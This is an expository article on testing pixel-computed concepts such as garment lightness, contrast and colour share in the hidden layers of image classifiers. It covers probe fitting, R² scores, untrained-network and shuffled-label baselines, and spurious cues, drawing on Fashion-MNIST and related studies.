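# Testing pixel-defined concepts at the hidden layers of image classifiers

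## Images as numbers, and properties computed from them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each entry in a fixed list of classes, such as "trouser", "coat" and "bag". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants come from training on labelled examples. Between the picture and the scores, the network computes several stages of intermediate numbers, called the hidden layers. Nobody assigns those numbers a meaning in advance, so researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, try to work out afterwards what information the numbers carry.

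One way to do that is to pick a property of the picture and check whether the hidden numbers track it. Some properties need a human judge, such as whether an animal is striped. Others can be computed from the picture with a short formula, such as how light a garment is or what share of a photograph is red. These computed properties are simple, but their exact values are available for every picture with very little computation. This makes it possible to ask whether a hidden layer represents the property, whether the classifier relies on it, what a picture looks like after an optimiser has maximised the property, and whether such a picture resembles anything in the training data. *Concept backpropagation* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) addresses some of these questions for the lightness of clothing.

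### From pixels to activations

A digital image is a rectangular grid of pixels, each holding one number or a short list of them. In a greyscale image, the number is the pixel's intensity, from black to white. A colour image usually has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. *Image representation*, a textbook chapter on image processing, describes a colour photograph as three stacked greyscale planes. Files mostly store whole numbers from 0 to 255. Programs usually convert these to fractions between 0 (black) and 1 (white) before calculating, because arithmetic on small whole numbers often overflows or has to be rounded.

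Researchers in this area often use two collections of small greyscale images. MNIST contains 70,000 handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) keeps that image size and format but replaces the digits with 70,000 product photographs from the online shop Zalando, in ten classes from T-shirts to ankle boots.

An image from either collection is a list of 28 × 28 = 784 numbers, and that list is all a classifier receives. The online textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning works through a bare-bones example for MNIST. The network has 30 hidden units. Each unit multiplies every one of the 784 intensities by a weight of its own, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed S-shaped curve that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the unit's activation. In symbols, if a is the list of numbers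 arriving at a layer, the list that leaves it is

a′ = σ(wa + b),

where w holds the weights, b the biases, and σ is the squeezing curve. Ten output units then do the same thing to the 30 activations, one output unit per digit, and the largest output is the network's guess. After training, this little network gets about 95 per cent of the test digits right.

Networks for images more often use convolutional layers, in which each unit takes input from only a small window and many units share the same weights. *Intelligence, physics and information* (2020) describes a classifier with two such layers and applies it to both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The first layer slides 20 different 5 × 5 patterns of weights across the image, one pixel at a time. If no border of zeros surrounds the image, each pattern fits in 24 × 24 positions, so the layer produces 20 grids of 24 × 24 sums. An operation called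 ReLU then sets negative sums to zero, and a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which shrinks the grids to 12 × 12. The second layer does the same with 50 patterns, each spanning all 20 grids, and produces 50 grids of 4 × 4. So 784 intensities become 2,880 activations, then 800, and the rest of the network turns those 800 into ten class scores. A layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector, which is a point in a space with 2,880 or 800 dimensions. Researchers who look for lightness "in a layer" look for it in the position of that point.

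The gradient of a number that the network computes from an image, such as one unit's activation, is the set of rates at which that number changes as each pixel gets brighter. Suppose a unit has just two input pixels, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.1. At intensities 0.5 and 0.3, its activation is 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. Raising the first pixel by 0.01 raises the activation by 0.02, and raising the second by 0.01 lowers it by 0.01, so the gradient of the activation with respect to the input is (2, −1). For an MNIST image, the gradient has 784 entries, one per pixel, and can be displayed as a picture.

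In a deep network, backpropagation computes these rates by working backwards from the chosen number, layer by layer. Training uses the same algorithm to determine how to change the weights while the images stay fixed, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Gradient ascent repeatedly computes the gradient and adds a small multiple of it to the image, gradually changing the image so that the chosen number increases.

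### Concepts labelled by people and concepts computed from pixels

The best-known way of looking for a concept in a hidden layer starts from human labels. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes the procedure for stripes. A researcher collects pictures with and without stripes, runs both sets through the network, records the layer's activations, and fits a simple classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Lee et al. note the drawback that someone has to prepare the pictures and their labels. The labels are also usually yes or no, which suits stripes better than a property that comes in degrees.

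A computed concept is defined by a concept function f, rather than by human judgement. The function takes an image x and returns a number for how much of the property x has. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, applied this idea to a network that plays chess. For them a concept is any user-defined function from the network's input to the real numbers. One of their functions returns 1 if the side to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took many others from the scoring code of the chess engine Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more. The value of f depends only on the input, so it is the same whichever layer one inspects and however long the network has trained.

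A formula for lightness can be applied to a photograph or to an optimiser's output that is half garment and half smear. Rating how striped that output is by eye would mean recruiting new people to judge an unfamiliar kind of picture. With the formula, an experimenter can check whether an image built to raise the network's internal estimate of lightness has in fact become lighter.

Many concepts fall in between. Hammersborg and Strümke also study "loopiness" in MNIST, and count the digits 0, 6, 8 and 9 as loopy. This takes one line of code, but it relies on a human-given class label, which a generated squiggle doesn't have. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, computed size, shape and texture by formula, but inside outlines of cell nuclei that came with the dataset as annotations. *Darks and Stripes* (2020),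 on whether dark clothes make people look slimmer, used a second neural network, PoseNet, to find the line of the upper body in each photograph, and averaged the pixel values along that line. It started with 1,000 photographs, removed those with horizontal stripes, and counted the darkest third of the rest as dark outfits and the lightest third as light ones. A manual check of 100 images found no errors. The arithmetic is simple, but the measure inherits any mistakes PoseNet makes, and it would be risky to run it on a synthetic image in which PoseNet might find no body.

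The labels are exact only with respect to the formula. The formula may not capture what people mean by "light" or "red", and quite a few reasonable formulas give different labels.

### The formulas

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the intensities of an image's n pixels, on the scale from 0 to 1. The simplest measure is mean intensity, the one that *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) uses as its definition of brightness:

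m(x) = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n.

Thresholded lightness counts pixels instead of averaging them. Choose a threshold t and divide the number of pixels brighter than t by the number of pixels that are not black:

L(x) = (number of pixels with xᵢ > t) / (number of pixels with xᵢ > 0).

The denominator counts non-black pixels to approximate the area of the garment, since the background in Fashion-MNIST is black. Hammersborg and Strümke use this measure in their clothing experiment, but their paper gives no value for t. Read literally, their wording also inverts the fraction, dividing non-black pixels by bright ones, which would make the number fall as a garment gets lighter. Since they set out to maximise lightness, they presumably meant the version above.

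Global contrast is the spread of intensities around their mean, in other words the standard deviation:

c(x) = √( ((x₁ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²) / n ).

Aydemir, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *Data Augmentation via Latent Diffusion for Saliency Prediction*, apply this formula to a patch of an image and call the result local contrast. Their printed formula for global contrast uses the deviations of the patch's pixels from the mean of the whole image, so it measures how far the patch departs from its surroundings. Others drop the square root and use the variance.

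A 4 × 4 image is enough to try these out. Here the black cells are background and the rest is a very crude garment:

```
0.0   0.2   0.3   0.0
0.3   0.9   0.8   0.2
0.4   0.7   0.6   0.1
0.0   0.0   0.0   0.0
```

Ten of the 16 pixels are not black, and four of those (0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6) are above the threshold of 0.5, so the lightness is 4/10 = 0.4. The intensities add up to 4.5, so the mean intensity is 4.5/16, or about 0.28. The contrast is about 0.30.

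Colour proportion has at least two natural versions. One goes by hue, the position of a colour on the colour wheel regardless of how pale or dark it is. It is the share of pixels whose hue falls within a chosen range:

P(x) = (number of pixels with hue in the range) / n.

The other adds up the values in one channel and divides by the total over all three. For red, with Rᵢ, Gᵢ and Bᵢ the three values of pixel i,

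Q(x) = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / (the sum of all Rᵢ, Gᵢ and Bᵢ).

These can differ completely, as the table below shows for three images of four pixels each. In the first, every pixel is pale pink (red 1.0, green 0.8, blue 0.8). The second has one pure red pixel and three black ones, and the third is a uniform mid-grey. The last column gives the mean of the red channel, which Aydemir and colleagues use as their colour measure.

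| Image | Share of pixels with a red hue | Red's share of total intensity | Mean red value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale pink everywhere | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| One pure red pixel, three black | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Uniform grey at 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The pink image is as red as an image can be when measured by hue, and the mostly black one is barely red, but channel share reverses their order. The grey image has a channel share of 0.33 because it contains equal amounts of red, green and blue, so that value means "no red cast" rather than "one third red". Greys and blacks have no hue, so in practice the hue measure needs an extra rule to exclude nearly colourless pixels, which means choosing another cutoff. A claim that some layer "encodes how red the picture is" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure the experimenter used.

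None of these measures is the same as perceived lightness, which is how light a surface looks to a person. *Image representation* notes that a stored 0.5 need not mean half the light of a stored 1.0. Most image files use a curved encoding (gamma) designed for displays, and under the common sRGB standard a stored 0.5 corresponds to about a fifth of the full light. Consumer cameras alter the values further to make pictures look attractive. Perceived lightness also depends on surroundings and colour. The same grey patch looks lighter against a dark surround than against a bright one, and pure green looks much lighter than pure blue, although the equal-weight average in *Darks and Stripes* gives both the same score.

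Xiao and colleagues made Fashion-MNIST from photographs on a light grey background and, near the end of their processing, negated the intensities, so light became dark and dark became light. The background is therefore black, and a garment that is bright in the stored data was actually dark. So "lightness" computed from the stored pixels is higher for darker cloth. This is not a problem for an experiment about what a network computes from its input, since the network only receives the stored values, but it would mislead a reader who took "lightness" to mean the lightness of the cloth.

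### What the choice of formula changes

The table below shows how small changes around the 4 × 4 garment affect its scores, with the threshold fixed at 0.5.

| Change to the image | Mean intensity | Lightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Same garment on an 8 × 8 black canvas | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Background at 0.01 instead of 0 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 added to every pixel | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
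| White background | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Every value halved | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Mean intensity depends heavily on how much of the frame the object fills. Putting the same garment on a canvas with four times the area cuts its mean intensity to a quarter, while its lightness stays the same because the denominator counts only garment pixels. In Fashion-MNIST, resizing gives every product the same longest edge, so the number of pixels a garment covers depends much more on its shape than on its real size. Narrow trousers, for example, cover fewer pixels than a pullover that fills the square. Mean intensity would therefore mix up shape with shade, which is a good reason to prefer lightness for clothes.

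The drawback of lightness is that its definition of background is fragile. If six black pixels are raised by 0.01, which no viewer would notice, all sixteen pixels count as garment and lightness falls from 0.40 to 0.25. Adding 0.05 to every pixel also lowers lightness, even though it makes the image brighter. This matters for generated images because a network whose final step is a sigmoid function never outputs an exact zero, so the rule "xᵢ > 0" would count the whole canvas as clothing. A small cutoff in place of zero, perhaps 0.05, solves the problem if it is fixed in advance and applied to real and generated images alike. The cutoff is also useful for the original photographs, because their background was a grey of 253 out of 255, which becomes 2 rather than 0 when negated.

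The experimenter also chooses the threshold, and each threshold defines a different property, so results for one threshold cover only one of these properties. On the unmodified 4 × 4 image, a threshold of 0.25 gives a lightness of 0.7, 0.35 gives 0.5, and 0.65 gives 0.3. Changing the threshold can also change which of two images scores higher. A garment in uniform mid-grey scores 1 with the threshold just below its shade and 0 with the threshold just above, while the score of a garment with a mixture of shades falls gradually as the threshold rises.

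Many programs normalise an image's pixel values before the image reaches the network. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) rescales MNIST's 256 grey levels to the range from 0 to 1, in effect dividing by 255. This is harmless if the threshold is divided by 255 too. Standardisation is riskier because it subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, so black becomes a negative number and "greater than 0" no longer means "not black". If the 4 × 4 image is standardised with its own mean and standard deviation but the two cutoffs stay at 0 and 0.5, the formula returns 4/7, about 0.57, for an image whose lightness is 0.4. It is safer to compute the concept function on the raw pixels and normalise only the network's input. If the program standardises each image by its own mean and standard deviation, every image reaches the network with a mean of 0 and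 a contrast of 1, so the network has no direct access to the original mean or contrast.

The last complication, and the one most likely to produce a false conclusion, is that simple pixel properties are correlated with the classes. A 2 uses more ink than a 1, for example. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* describes a program that uses only the average darkness of each digit in the training set and assigns a new image to the digit with the closest average. It gets 22.25 per cent of MNIST's test images right, against about 10 per cent for guessing. So a network that has learnt to tell digits apart will have activations that partly predict darkness, even if darkness plays no part in its calculations, because the digit itself is a clue to darkness. Lightness in Fashion-MNIST probably has less of this problem than mean intensity does, since it divides out the garment's area, but ankle boots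 and summer dresses may still come in different shades. The dataset also excludes white products because they had too little contrast with the background. After negation those would have been the darkest garments, so there are few images at the low end of the lightness scale.

Changing an image's brightness can also change the class a classifier assigns to it. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* tests this on a small convolutional network with no normalisation step and 91 per cent accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. The experimenters shifted the average brightness of the test images to 21 levels while changing the images as little as possible in other ways. For this property, that means adding the same constant to every pixel and clipping any value that leaves the valid range. As the images got brighter, the network assigned fewer of them to "sandal"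 and "sneaker" and more to "ankle boot", "bag" and "trouser". The experimenters suggest that brightness makes gaps and outlines, such as the space between two trouser legs or the handle of a bag, easier or harder to make out. That seems plausible, though they did not test it separately. The added constant brightens the background as well as the garment, so the result concerns mean intensity. Based on the table above, thresholded lightness might well have fallen in the same images.

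### Why gradient ascent cannot maximise a count

Gradient ascent on L fails to produce an image that maximises lightness, because L is built from counts. Brightening the pixel at 0.4 in the 4 × 4 image to 0.41, 0.45 or 0.49 leaves four pixels above 0.5 and the lightness at exactly 0.4. Brightening it to 0.51 puts a fifth pixel above 0.5, and the lightness jumps to 0.5. The rate of change is zero on either side of the jump and undefined at the jump. For every non-black pixel, a change smaller than the distance to the nearest cutoff alters neither count. The gradient is therefore zero for almost every possible image, and a gradient ascent step leaves the image unchanged.

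Real Fashion-MNIST images are among the exceptions to "almost every", because their background pixels sit exactly on the cutoff between black and not black. Brightening one of these pixels by any amount, however small, raises the denominator from 10 to 11 and lowers the lightness from 0.40 to about 0.36. The drop stays the same size however small the change in brightness, so the slope is not finite and there is no usable gradient at these points either. The hue version of colour proportion is also a count and has the same defect.

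The averaged measures do have proper gradients. Mean intensity has a gradient of 1/n at every pixel, so gradient ascent brightens the whole picture evenly until it is white. The gradient of contrast at pixel i is (xᵢ − m)/(n·c), which is positive for pixels lighter than average and negative for darker ones, so ascent makes the light parts lighter and the dark parts darker. The channel-share version of colour proportion also has a proper gradient, unless the image is entirely black.

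Replacing the hard test "is this pixel above t?" with an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around t produces a soft count, to which every pixel near the threshold contributes a slope. A steeper curve brings the soft count closer to the real one, but is also flatter away from the threshold. Lightness alone doesn't require any of this, because painting all of a garment's pixels white gives it a lightness of 1.

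The network's own version of the property is worth optimising. A probe is a small model that predicts L(x) from a hidden layer's activations. It is trained to predict the count, but it is built from weighted sums, and its output is a smooth or nearly smooth function of the pixels. It therefore has a gradient with respect to the input, which Hammersborg and Strümke use to guide their search. The search increases the probe's estimate of lightness without using the count directly. The estimate agrees with the count only as far as the probe has learnt to predict L, and the two may not agree at all on images unlike those the probe was fitted to.

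## Reading a pixel property from a hidden layer

### Fitting and scoring a probe

The usual way to build a probe is concept detection, which Hammersborg and Strümke took over from the work of McGrath and colleagues on chess. Applied to the lightness of clothing, it has four steps:

1. Compute the lightness f(x) of many images.
2. Run the same images through the trained classifier, whose weights stay fixed, and record the activations of one hidden layer. Each image now has a vector of activations, h, and a number, f(x).
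3. Fit a probe that predicts f(x) from h, using only part of the images.
4. Apply the probe to the remaining images and compare its readings with the true values.

For a yes-or-no property, f(x) is 1 or 0, and the probe passes a weighted sum of the activations through the S-shaped curve σ. Fitting the probe means finding the weights w and the constant b that minimise the average over the training images of

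(σ(w · h + b) − f(x))² + λ‖w‖₁ + λ|b|.

The first term is the squared error. The second is the L1 penalty, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An L1 penalty drives many weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses a small share of the activations. McGrath and colleagues needed a penalty like this because each layer of their network has 16,384 activations, and a probe with that many free weights can easily fit chance patterns in the training data. They fitted each continuous concept on 100,000 chess positions, chose λ on another 30,000 and computed the final score on 30,000 more.

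For a property that comes in degrees, such as lightness, Hammersborg and Strümke omit the curve σ, so the probe's reading is w · h + b. This reading rises fastest in the direction w, which is the concept vector. It can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so a probe can return a lightness of 1.3 even though no image has that lightness.

The standard score for such a probe is R², the share of the property's variation that the probe accounts for:

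R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of f(x) from its mean).

Suppose four test garments have lightness 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the probe returns 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. The squared errors add up to 0.02 and the squared distances from the mean of 0.5 add up to 0.20, so R² is 1 − 0.02/0.20 = 0.9. A probe that always returned 0.5 would score 0, and a worse one would score below 0. R² also depends on how much lightness varies across the test images. If the four true values were 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 and the probe made errors of the same size, R² would be only 0.2.

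For yes-or-no properties, McGrath and colleagues correct accuracy for guessing. Random guessing gets half the answers right on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so they convert an accuracy a into 2a − 1, which turns 81 per cent into 0.62. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated the chess experiment on open-source networks and used the same score. Their printed formula sums the differences between prediction and label, which would give −1 for a perfect probe, but the surrounding text makes clear that they meant to count matches.

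McGrath and colleagues admit that no R² threshold determines when a concept counts as present, so they compare scores between layers instead. Because they use the same fitting procedure at every layer, they argue that a higher score at layer 10 than at layer 5 must come from the network. Every layer of their network has the same number of activations. The argument is weaker for the small MNIST classifier, which has 2,880 activations after one layer and 800 after the next, because a probe on the earlier layer also has more weights.

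### What a layer carries without any training

For mean intensity, a high R² may be guaranteed by algebra. Take a layer without any squeezing or clipping, h = Wx + b, in which W has one row of weights for each unit and one column for each of the n pixels. A linear probe with weights v and constant c returns

v · h + c = (Wᵀv) · x + v · b + c.

Mean intensity is also a weighted sum of the pixels, with the weight 1/n on each. The probe therefore equals mean intensity for every possible image exactly when

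Wᵀv = (1/n, 1/n, …, 1/n) and c = −v · b.

Wᵀv is a linear combination of the rows of W, and varying v produces every such combination. The set of these combinations is called the row space of W. So a suitable probe exists whenever the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1) lies in the row space, whether or not the network has been trained.

For example, suppose a layer has two units that compute 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.1 and −x₁ + 3x₂ from the pixel intensities x₁ and x₂. Neither unit computes the mean intensity, but a probe that adds 0.4 times the first activation to 0.3 times the second and subtracts 0.04 returns 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which is the mean. At intensities 0.5 and 0.3, the activations are 0.8 and 0.4, and the probe returns 0.32 + 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.40, the correct mean.

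If a layer has at least as many units as there are pixels, and its weights are independent random numbers from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 its rows span the whole space, so some linear combination of them equals the all-ones vector. In a convolutional layer, one filter is enough to recover the sum of the pixels, provided its weights don't sum to zero. Adding up the filter's outputs over all positions gives the sum of its weights times the sum of the pixels, plus a constant. This is exact except for pixels near the border, which fewer windows cover, and those contribute nothing if they are black.

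A narrow layer usually doesn't determine the average pixel value exactly. The 30-unit MNIST network's weight matrix has 30 rows in a space of 784 dimensions, and the all-ones vector will almost never lie in their span. A probe might still do quite well, because it only has to work on images of digits, where neighbouring pixels tend to be light or dark together. This makes the average easier to predict from 30 weighted sums than it would be for random noise.

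The exact argument fails for ReLU layers. Each unit now outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise, so there may be no single set of probe weights that works for every image. Two units with opposite weights solve this, because the difference between their outputs is the original weighted sum, max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. Untrained layers don't usually contain exact opposites, but a wide one comes close. Suppose a layer has n inputs and N units without biases, and its weights are independent random numbers, symmetric around zero, with variance s². Let Sᵢ be the sum of unit i's weights, and let the probe weight for that unit be 2Sᵢ / (N·n·s²). Averaged over random draws of the layer's weights, the probe's output is exactly the mean intensity, because each possible unit is as likely as its opposite. The error for any one network shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A high R² when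 probing a wide ReLU layer for mean intensity is therefore no evidence that the network has learnt anything about brightness.

Piece counts in chess are a direct counterpart to pixel properties. McGrath and colleagues could read the number of pieces on each side from the raw input and from every layer of a chess network, at every stage of training. The input has separate grids for each type of piece, so a piece count is just a sum of inputs.

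Their results also show that a probe can miss a property that is linear in the input. The difference between the two sides' piece counts is just as linear in the input as the counts are, yet their probes could predict it only after the network had trained, which they attribute to the probes' sparsity. The same could easily happen with mean intensity. Suppose the images have mean intensities that average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A pixel probe with 784 weights of 1/784 makes no errors, but its weights add up to 1, so at λ = 0.01 its penalty is 0.01. A probe that ignores the image and always returns 0.3 has a squared error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.003 for its constant, a total of 0.0055. Fitting would therefore favour a less accurate probe over the perfect one. Rescaling f to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before fitting reverses that comparison, and is a sensible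 precaution with properties whose values vary this little.

Thresholded lightness is a harder target because it isn't linear in the pixels. Scaling the 4 × 4 garment to 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of its original brightness raises its mean intensity in equal steps of about 0.07, but its lightness values are 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.4. A linear probe on the pixels can't reproduce these values, because its output would also change in equal steps.

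ReLU units can do part of the work. For a small width ε, the expression

(max(0, xᵢ − t) − max(0, xᵢ − t − ε)) / ε

is 0 for pixels below the threshold t, 1 for pixels above t + ε, and rises in between. With two units per pixel, a linear probe can therefore add up a soft count of the bright pixels. Two more units per pixel would count the non-black pixels. But lightness is the first count divided by the second, and a linear probe can't divide. It could be accurate only if garment area varied little or if later layers approximated the division.

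So a high R² for lightness would be more informative than one for mean intensity, but still hard to interpret alone, because lighter garments also tend to have brighter pixels on average and a linear probe can use that correlation. Hammersborg and Strümke report neither the R² of their lightness probe nor a comparison with raw pixels, so it is unclear how much the probe's result depends on what the classifier computes.

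### Baselines

For every concept, McGrath and colleagues included a control probe fitted directly to the pixels. By information theory, a layer can rearrange or lose information about the image but cannot add any. McGrath and colleagues point out that a picture with scrambled or even encrypted pixels still contains all its information, though nobody could see anything in it. A network can, however, make a property more accessible by putting it into a form that a weak probe can read. If a probe predicts lightness better from the hidden layer than from the pixels, the layer has made lightness more accessible. For mean intensity, an unpenalised pixel probe already scores a perfect 1, so no hidden layer can do better.

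But a probe on a layer can outperform a probe on the pixels even if the layer has learnt nothing, because random ReLU units also compute nonlinear functions of the image. A probe on an untrained copy of the network controls for this. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) fitted linear probes to the upper layers of two untrained image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, using generated images of single objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. The probes chose between seven values of each feature, so guessing would have been right 14.3 per cent of the time. Probes on AlexNet's last convolutional layer and on ResNet-50 identified colour perfectly. On another set of images, showing large letters made up of small ones, probes on the untrained AlexNet could name either letter more than 60 per cent of the time, against 4.3 per cent for guessing. Telling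 a few distinct colours apart is easier than estimating a proportion. Still, a researcher who probed only the trained networks could have concluded that training made colour decodable, when it already was.

Probes can also read a property more accurately from the untrained network than from the trained one. After Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify one of the features, probes read that feature more accurately than before, unless they had already been perfect. They read the other features less accurately, though still better than chance. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, probes on the trained AlexNet read colour almost perfectly but read shape less accurately than probes on the untrained network did. A lightness probe that scores 0.8 on a trained layer might therefore be evidence that training strengthened the lightness information, left it unchanged or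 suppressed it, depending on whether a probe on the untrained layer scores 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95.

More recent work treats the untrained network as a formal null hypothesis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running the same analysis on the same architecture with random weights, and accepting a finding only if the trained network clearly differs. For probing, this test removed some false discoveries and made many effects considerably smaller. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds finer controls, which keep one property of the trained weights and randomise everything else. These controls can separate, for example, the effect of the weights' size from the effect of the patterns in them.

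Shuffled labels help check whether a probe's score reflects overfitting or overlap between the training and held-out images. If a layer has 800 activations and the researcher has 800 images, a linear probe with a constant can usually fit any 800 numbers exactly, including random ones, so a perfect fit to the training images is not evidence that the layer encodes the property. McGrath and colleagues ran their procedure on random numbers in place of a concept, and the chess replication by Hammersborg and Strümke includes a concept with random labels. A probe trained on shuffled labels should score close to 0 or below on held-out images. If it scores clearly higher, the two sets probably overlap, for example because the same photograph appears in both. McGrath and colleagues removed duplicate positions before splitting their data to avoid such overlap.

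None of these controls deals with the correlation between lightness and class. Shuffling destroys that correlation along with everything else, so a probe that merely recognises ankle boots passes the shuffled-label test. A researcher can easily estimate the size of the problem by replacing each garment's lightness with the average for its class and computing R². If 40 per cent of the variance in lightness lies between classes, a layer that contained only the class would give an R² of 0.4. The remedy is to use images in which the property and the class are unrelated, as Hermann and Lampinen did by combining shapes, textures and colours freely. With Fashion-MNIST, a researcher could re-render every garment at the same range of brightness levels, recompute f(x), and test whether the probe follows the changes within each class. Scoring the probe separately on coats, bags and so on takes less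 work and would catch much of the same problem.

The depth of the layer also matters. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) examines which images lie close together in each layer, without using probes. Its 900 images are divided into nine low-level categories, each containing images with similar values of one feature, such as pixel variance. In the early layers of every network studied, more than 48 per cent of an image's nearest neighbours shared a low-level category with it. This share fell markedly in the late layers of networks trained to classify, while two networks trained without class labels, DINOv2 and iGPT, stayed sensitive to these features until late. This suggests that in a Fashion-MNIST classifier, lightness should be easiest to read in early layers, where a pixel baseline is also strongest, and that a probe is more likely to use class as a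 substitute for lightness in later layers.

A property can become less prominent and still be readable from a hidden layer, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the classifier relies on that property. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether a picture contained a particular object. They could read the colours and number of the other objects from the models' hidden states with almost perfect accuracy, though the models didn't need this information to answer. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that AlexNet tends to classify by texture, yet a linear probe on its convolutional layers identified an object's shape 77.9 per cent of the time and its texture 65.6 per cent.

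### High accuracy from the wrong cue

A probe that beats every baseline may still have learned a different property that occurs alongside the intended one. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how often this happens with probes for everyday objects. Strümke also co-authored the clothing experiment.

They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and recorded activations from a late layer. Their concepts were 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, from the Broden dataset, which marks where the object is in each picture. They trained each probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without, and tested it on 100 of each. All 148 probes separated their training pictures perfectly, as expected with far more activations than pictures.

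They then trained probes on pictures that did not contain the object. For "horse", they fitted an ordinary probe and collected 50 horseless pictures that it classified as containing a horse. They trained a second probe to tell these false alarms from other horseless pictures. If the first probe had depended only on horses, the second should have been useless at detecting them. Averaged over all the concepts, the ordinary probes were right 81 per cent of the time and the false-alarm probes 74 per cent. The two concept vectors for an object also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which are often in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

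Some of this agreement comes from the design. The first probe selects the training pictures for the second, so the second partly copies the first, whatever features the first relies on. The false alarms for "horse" might also include cows, and responding to a cow's legs and fur is a poor reason to call a horse detector misaligned. The 74 per cent shows that a probe can score well without having seen any examples of its concept, but it is weaker evidence about how much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from backgrounds.

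A second test addresses that more directly. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cut the objects out of the test pictures and put them on random backgrounds that didn't contain the concept. They call the accuracy on these pictures hard accuracy, and guessing would score 0.5. They also tried segmentation probes, which learn to respond where the object is, and pooled versions of both kinds of probe, which must give a feature the same weight wherever it occurs.

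| Probe | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.829 | 0.551 |
| Ordinary, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 | 0.590 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 |

An ordinary probe loses most of its advantage over guessing when the background no longer helps. The ranking also changes, with the pooled ordinary probe scoring best on ordinary accuracy and the pooled segmentation probe scoring best on hard accuracy. Part of the drop may have other causes, because pasted backgrounds make odd pictures and objects may cover as little as 1 per cent of the image, which sometimes leaves little to detect. But images that the team generated from the probes also contained roads for "car" and grass for "horse", which is consistent with the probes using the surroundings.

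Their third measure, robustness to harmless changes, is less persuasive because a probe can score well on it while having nothing to do with the picture. It measures how little of the change in activations lies along the concept vector when, for instance, someone flips a picture. The ordinary probes score 0.989 for flipping, where 1 is perfect. A direction chosen at random would score roughly 0.997 in a space of around 100,000 dimensions, which is about what this layer has for pictures of the usual size.

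Lightness is in most ways easier to test than "horse". A probe can learn from tens of thousands of labelled images instead of 100, and the black background contains no grass or roads that could stand in for the concept. The likely stand-ins are the garment's class, area and mean intensity. The formula also makes it easy to construct a version of hard accuracy, by changing lightness while holding mean intensity fixed, or the reverse, and checking which one the probe's output tracks. Pooling suits lightness because moving a bright pixel elsewhere on the garment leaves lightness unchanged. In the small convolutional network, a pooled probe needs 20 weights instead of 2,880 for the first layer and 50 instead of 800 for the second, so it is much less able to memorise its training data.

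### Curved regions instead of directions

All the probes so far fit a single direction in which the property increases. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that there is no reason to expect a network to arrange a concept that way. For example, a layer might place tigers, lions, zebras and cows in four clusters at the corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras. A straight line can separate any one cluster from the other three, so the classifier can recognise each animal, but no straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones. A linear probe for stripes would therefore fail, even though striped and plain animals occupy separate regions of the layer's activation space.

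Their alternative looks at closeness. A radial kernel κ(h, h′) is a function that is large when two activation vectors are near each other and falls towards zero with distance. For a new image with activations h, they define the concept density as

ρ(h) = (average of κ over the positive examples) − (average of κ over the negative examples).

The density is positive where examples of the concept predominate. The method used in practice is a support vector classifier, which achieves much the same with only a subset of the examples. The concept activation region is the part of the space that this classifier assigns to the concept. It can have curved borders and consist of several separate pieces.

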